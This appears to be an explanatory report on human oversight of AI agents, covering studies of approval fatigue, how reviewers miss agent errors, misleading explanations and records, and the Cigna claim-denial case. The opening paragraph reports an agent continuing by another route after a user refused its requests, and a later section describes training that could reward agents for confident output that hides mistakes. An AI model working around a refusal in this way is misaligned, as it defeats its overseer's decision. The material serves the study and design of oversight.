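An agent can also work around a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests and the agent continued by another route. This is useful if the first route was merely inconvenient, but a buyer who rejects a supplier because of its poor security doesn't want the agent to order from the same supplier through a reseller. A refusal should therefore state which outcome is forbidden as well as which action.

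### How often people approve agents' requests

Users approved 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, a coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They may not have been careless, since most requests were probably harmless. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

A test with planted commands is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. If the buyer behaved the same way, they would be least alert after approving the first 50 steps, near the end, when the agent signs the order and pays the deposit.

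The testers had no files of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change that replaced most approvals with an automated check, which stopped far more of the same commands. Automated checks can reduce the number of requests people have to read, but they miss some harmful actions too.

This habit of approving without reading is called approval fatigue, and it affects even people who are careful in other ways. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code is a poor substitute for checking actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the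 finished program. Similarly, a buyer using a purchasing agent could check the invoice thoroughly and never notice that the agent had emailed out the home addresses.

Some requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files (some reports had both problems). A request to "submit form 3" would be just as unhelpful to the buyer. It should state that the form commits the lender to $46,000 and how much it would cost to cancel.

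Reducing the number of approval requests doesn't necessarily make people read them more carefully. Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action individually. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

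People seem more likely to object when they can see the whole task. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those users may have changed their minds about what they wanted, so the 39% figure doesn't show how many bad plans they caught.

### What people miss in a record of an agent's steps

A full record of an agent's actions helps an auditor, but a user has to find the mistake in it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people find such mistakes in three studies at Microsoft Research. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that works through a web browser.

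In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The screen showed the plan, each action, summaries and screenshots. Among the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 was wrong when the task was to put a pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 when it was to list tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 when it was to compare the cost of an aquarium's annual passes and day tickets.

The errors were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the correct saving. In the failed pizza attempt, the basket contained two items, but the record listed three and the participant believed it. An agent comparing laptop quotes could similarly guess a missing warranty price, and the buyer would see a table with no obvious gap.

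The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They took almost nine minutes on average with the specification and about six and a half with each of the others. Each type of summary was used for different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

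Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show sensible steps without revealing that the agent did one of them badly.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked the specification to the full record of steps. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

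| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new display helped people find errors about 15% faster, although the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance. It didn't help them find more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from participants no longer rejecting right answers.

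The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old display, people were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have sent the unsure approvals to a second reader. With the new display, they were about equally sure in both cases. The researchers suggest that the green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this, since the display ticked a requirement whenever the agent's record listed it as met. This result is also uncertain, but a company that buys a clearer display should measure whether its staff catch more errors, because their confidence could be misleading.

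### Shortcuts that developers use

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers who regularly use software agents at work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when agents were much less capable than they are now.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, wrote a plan with it and divided the job into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched it work. The researchers think this was partly because the pieces were small enough to check afterwards, so the same approach might fail on longer tasks.

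Checking afterwards was tiring. Developers found the agent's code harder to understand than their own, and when they asked for a correction, they felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else. They used four shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the work.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
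- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary because nobody can read everything an agent produces. Some are much safer than others. Tests are a good shortcut if a person has checked that they cover the right things. For the laptop order, software could confirm that it is for 40 machines, costs less than $50,000 and goes to an approved supplier. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the riskiest shortcut, because the person has the least chance of noticing a mistake. If the buyer doesn't understand the laptops' security requirements, someone from the IT team should approve that part of the plan.

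### Does overseeing agents erode the skills it requires?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening, but still has to take over when the machine fails. People are often left with the rare and difficult cases, which they are least prepared to handle.

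Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. In their view, an agent produces more material than its overseer can follow, and most of its requests are routine, so the overseer gets used to approving them quickly. The overseer also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the knowledge needed to recognise a mistake. New employees may never acquire that knowledge.

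They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward agents for producing more output like that, which would make later mistakes even harder to notice.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The authors reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point is stronger than the second, because the buyer could learn within a few months which suppliers' quotes the agent tends to misread, provided the lender doesn't keep changing the model.

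The authors think better tools and explanations will solve only part of the problem, because explanations still need an alert reader and no display can fix an exhausting shift. The third Microsoft study supports this view, since its improved display did not change the number of missed errors.

Critics of the claim that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary argue that nobody has demonstrated it, that regulations require oversight now, and that training on people's approvals can't replace oversight if those people have stopped paying attention.

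The argument is plausible, but the evidence for its central claim is still indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own experience, and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures how much worse a purchasing team becomes at checking an agent after a year. A direct test would follow two similar teams, one of which kept making some purchases by hand, and compare how many errors each caught.

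Some of the proposed remedies are easy enough to try without waiting for such a study, such as having overseers record their own view before they see the agent's, rotating staff between tasks, and making sure that the approver doesn't benefit from a quick approval. Another recommendation is for people to regularly do the work without AI. Suppose the lender makes 50 purchases like this a month, and the agent saves the buyer 90 minutes on each, even after allowing for 30 minutes of checking. Doing five by hand would give up 7.5 of the 75 hours saved.

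### The case for more autonomy

Requiring approval for every action removes much of the benefit of using an agent. Reading everything properly takes the buyer longer than doing the job by hand, and approving each step in eight seconds saves time but provides little protection. Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a coding agent that ran for 25 hours. Approving each of the agent's steps would have required someone on duty overnight.

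Experienced users have moved away from step-by-step approval. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent, and argues that people need to be able to intervene when it matters rather than approve everything.

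This is a sensible aim, but the interruption rate doesn't show that people intervene at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. In the laptop order, a button would help only if the buyer noticed the wrong warranty price before the agent signed.

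A company can also make intervention less urgent by limiting the damage an agent can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic report that requests fell by 84% when Claude Code could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area with restricted access to the rest of the computer. This protection depends on setting up the sandbox correctly. The purchasing agent could safely research and compare laptops in a sandbox, but it would have to leave to place the order.

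Agents' finished work still falls short too often for a company to accept it unchecked. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%.

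At a success rate of 41.3%, about 59 of every 100 projects were worse than a professional's. Some of those may still have been useful, and freelance projects are a poor guide to how often an agent would order the wrong laptops. But a company that delegated similar projects would need someone who can tell good work from bad. If the success rate keeps rising, that person will see fewer failures and may become less alert to them, as Bainbridge's argument implies.

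The lender can use its own records to decide when to give an agent more freedom, one type of task at a time. If the agent makes 50 purchases in a row without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 6%. That might be low enough to let it order returnable stationery without the buyer's approval, but it should still need that approval for a $46,000 contract.

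## When do records and explanations make oversight worse?

An agent's records can help the lender decide how much freedom to give it, and an underwriter who sees how a system reached its result should find it easier to correct. But records and explanations can also make oversight worse. Extra detail can distract a reviewer from an obvious mistake, and a stored approval can make it look as if someone reviewed a decision when no one did. Checking whether reviewers pay attention means monitoring them at work. A company may also stop keeping records if it fears what they could reveal.

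### Too much detail to notice the mistake

The best-known evidence comes from four experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), in which 3,800 people estimated what apartments had sold for. Nearly all had a model's help. Some saw only its prediction, while others also saw the calculation, which added $1,000 for every square foot and $350,000 for every bathroom.

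People who saw a calculation with two factors were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so the display did explain the model. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-factor model without its calculation. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the model's price was too high because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and didn't account for the single bedroom. People who could see the calculation corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

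The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices closer to the US average. In a third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had drawn attention away from the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants about it. Those participants corrected the price more, and seeing the calculation made no detectable difference among them.

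The problem therefore seems to be what the screen draws attention to, which a company can change. An underwriter who sees that 0 + 40 + 15 + 30 makes 85 points may check the addition and overlook the income. A line at the top of the screen reading "declared income 4,200, extracted income 2,400" would work like the warning about bathrooms. But the participants were members of the public, and an underwriter who uses the same points table every day may find it less distracting.

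Detailed records can also make a checker too suspicious, at least when the checker is a language model. In *How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation came either with no account of how an assistant had chosen it or with one that varied in length. The models caught almost every planted error in all cases. But as the accounts became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the worst-affected model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

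The models often responded that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name sharply reduced wrong rejections but did not eliminate them. The longer accounts barely affected the two Claude models in the test. A lender that uses one model to check another should label every quoted figure with its source document and count wrong rejections as well as missed errors.

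### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave 1,626 people one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, or answering law school entrance test questions. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other.

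On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation did not raise this further (88%), because explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. The law school questions showed the same pattern. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes themselves.

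*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with a language model and tested a remedy. In the study, 308 people received yes-or-no questions that most people guess wrong, along with an AI's answer. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
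|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People caught errors best when they saw sources without an explanation. But if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time, they would give more correct answers overall with both sources and an explanation, because they would reject fewer of the AI's correct answers. A lender whose AI reads payslips very accurately could therefore add explanations to the sources it shows reviewers, see their overall accuracy rise, and not notice that they were missing more of the AI's mistakes.

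The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. People also spent half a minute longer on wrong answers shown with only sources than on wrong answers shown alone. Quoting the relevant line of the payslip on screen would save an underwriter most of that time.

Sources can also give false reassurance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which users took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "legitimacy laundering" for documents that lend authority to a conclusion they don't support. They advise showing the exact passage and displaying conflicting sources instead of quietly reconciling them. Results from Kim and colleagues give some support to displaying conflicts. When an explanation contradicted itself, people agreed with the wrong answer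 70% of the time, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high school graduates judged an AI's answers to science and maths problems that were mostly too hard for them. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants accepted 54% of the wrong answers with no explanation, 54% with the full reasoning trace, 58% with an argument for the answer, and 47% with arguments for and against it.

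The paper's abstract claims that traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, but in these figures the trace increased acceptance only of correct ones. Each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so the gap between 54% and 47% could easily be chance. Bansal and colleagues had already tried highlighting the evidence for the AI's second choice as well as its first, and found no significant gain in accuracy. Showing both sides is worth testing on loan files, but it may not work.

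Staff preferences are a poor guide to which display to buy. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people rated the one-sided arguments the most helpful, but these also led them to accept the most wrong answers. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. The 50 participants preferred formats that laid out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding planted errors in plain step-by-step text. The preferred formats also led them to mark correct reasoning as wrong more often.

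Other remedies have drawbacks too. *PaperTrail* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that marking uncertain words or withholding a direct answer makes people less likely to accept the AI's mistakes. But these methods often slow people down and do not reliably help them judge when to trust the AI.

### 300,000 signed denials

In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had a system called PxDx that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. The software compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an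 average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, or about 1.2 seconds each. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would have allowed less than ten seconds per claim even if the doctor had worked full time on denials. Yet each denial letter carried a doctor's signature, and a log with a "reviewed by" field would have had that field filled in for every denial.

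Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple way to match codes, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. The last point does not help a patient with an unexpected bill. The complaint is also about the missing review, so it would still apply if every denial had been correct.

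Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits at the end of March 2025 but allowed the patients to amend them. The judge let the claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge pointed to Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care.

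Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when the parties filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. The filing records no finding on whether Cigna broke the law.

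The reviews looked genuine in the approval records, but the time they took suggested otherwise. A company that wants its log to show whether a review took place should therefore store not only the reviewer's name and approval, but at least which documents the reviewer opened and for how long.

### Who takes the blame?

A signature also determines who looks responsible afterwards. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

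Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators received much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. An approval log can mislead an investigator in the same way, because it records that an underwriter pressed a button but not whether the company made a proper review possible.

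With each approval, the lender could record how many files were waiting, how much time the schedule allowed, whether the payslip was on the screen, and whether the underwriter could change the outcome. An auditor who found 140 files in a day's queue would have reason to question the manager who set the workload. But Elish's argument doesn't excuse every reviewer. The same record would be evidence against an underwriter who had 20 minutes and the payslip in front of them and still approved the refusal without reading it.

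Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers justify important decisions in their own words. This is harder to fake than a ticked box, but staff can paste the same sentence into every file or have a language model write one. The rule could also backfire if it applied only to overrides. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people let more errors through when they had to do extra typing to reject a figure. The lender should require a short reason for approvals too, perhaps on a random tenth of files to limit the work.

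### Measuring attention without spying on staff

Each common measure of a reviewer's attention has a weakness.

**Review time** exposes extreme cases, such as a file reviewed in 1.2 seconds, but if the lender sets a three-minute minimum, an underwriter can meet it by leaving the file open without reading it.

Override rates are worse as a target. If the payslip reader gets 50 of 10,000 incomes wrong and a manager expects reviewers to change 2% of them, the reviewers have to make 200 changes, at least 150 of them to figures that were already right. A low rate doesn't prove inattention either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and often recognised its errors, but they rarely changed their own ratings, whether the AI was right or wrong.

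**Comparisons with the source** may be more informative. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model reviewed financial briefs, some containing a planted error, and could look up only a limited number of figures in the original company reports. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The reviewer was an AI, so the percentages don't carry over to people. But an underwriter who never opens the payslip can't find a misread income either, unless another figure on the screen contradicts it. It is simple to log whether underwriters open the payslip, though they could learn to open it without reading it.

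**Planted errors** are the hardest measure to game because reviewers have to find them. Airports test screeners the same way, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. The result still depends on how obvious the errors are. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors overall, 29% of those that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. A manager could therefore make the same underwriter look careless by planting subtle errors, or diligent by planting obvious ones. Planted errors should resemble the mistakes the system makes, and the software must restore the true figure before any decision takes effect.

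If the lender planted errors in 12 of the 600 files that underwriters review each month, reviewing those 12 would take about four hours at 20 minutes a file. The greater harm may be to trust. A record of every pause and missed error is close surveillance, and employees have data protection rights over it. The EU AI Act also lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, so using a model to score underwriters' attention could give the lender new duties.

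The lender can reduce the intrusion by telling staff about the tests, reporting results for the team as a whole, and deleting individual scores after a few months. When the catch rate falls, it should look at the workload before disciplining anyone. If the results affect bonuses, underwriters have a reason to warn one another about planted files. These safeguards are sensible but need testing, because experiments with planted errors generally measure how many errors people find, not how monitoring changes a workplace.

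### Why a company might prefer not to know

A detailed log is also a risk to the company that keeps it. Over Regulation B's 25-month retention period, the lender would accumulate payslips from about 250,000 applications, and anyone who stole the archive would have the applicants' names, employers and sometimes sick pay or union dues. The log's prompts and cut-offs are also commercially valuable, and an applicant who knew them could tailor an application to pass.

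The records may also end up in court. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in the California case. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's use of an algorithm called nH Predict has also forced that insurer to turn over internal information. An executive who reads about the 1.2-second figure may conclude that it is safer not to record such numbers.

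US courts can penalise a company that fails to preserve electronic records once it expects a lawsuit, and the penalties are severe if it meant to keep them from the other side. These penalties do little about records the company never created. If no law requires a lender to time its underwriters' reviews, for example, it can choose not to time them.

Records can help the defence too. Cigna argued, with a supporting affidavit, that PxDx had not denied the claims of three of the plaintiffs. The judge accepted that these three could not sue over the software, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. An insurer that couldn't tell which process had handled each claim would struggle to make that argument. Good logs are therefore more useful to a company that expects them to show proper reviews than to one whose reviews are a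 formality.

### Separate views of the same record

Most of these conflicts ease if the lender stores a full record but shows each person only the part they need. A layered record for a loan decision might look like this:

| Layer | Contents | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Review screen | Declared and extracted income, the matching line of the payslip, any warning | Underwriter |
| Case file | Full payslip, credit report, points, model versions, approvals | Underwriter on request, complaints staff, auditors |
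| Technical file | Prompts, reasoning traces, vendors' documents | Auditors who state a reason |
| Reviewer file | Time per file, documents opened, results on planted errors | A small team outside the underwriter's line of management |

The system should log each time someone opens either of the two lower layers, so that there is a record if they look up a neighbour's finances or a colleague's test results out of curiosity.

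The review screen has the most experimental support, since experiments have tested warnings about unusual cases and links to sources. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's calculation until the user asks for it, but they did not test this. The evidence on layered displays for agents is less encouraging. When Microsoft's researchers linked a short summary to the full record, people found errors somewhat faster but caught no more of them. Restricted access is ordinary security practice, and none of these experiments tested its effect on oversight.

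Deleting personal data from a tamper-evident log takes care, because removing an entry breaks the hash chain. If the chain holds only the payslip's hash, the lender can delete the image and leave the chain intact. A hash alone doesn't hide a short entry such as an income, because a computer can hash every whole number up to 10,000 in a fraction of a second and find the match. The lender should append a long random number to each figure before hashing it, and delete that number along with the figure.

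Layered access to records does not remove the incentive to record less, because a court can still order a company to hand over a restricted file, even if it limits who may read it. Only a duty to create the record addresses that incentive directly, and existing duties are uneven. For example, Regulation B covers an applicant's payslip but not how long the underwriter spent reading it.
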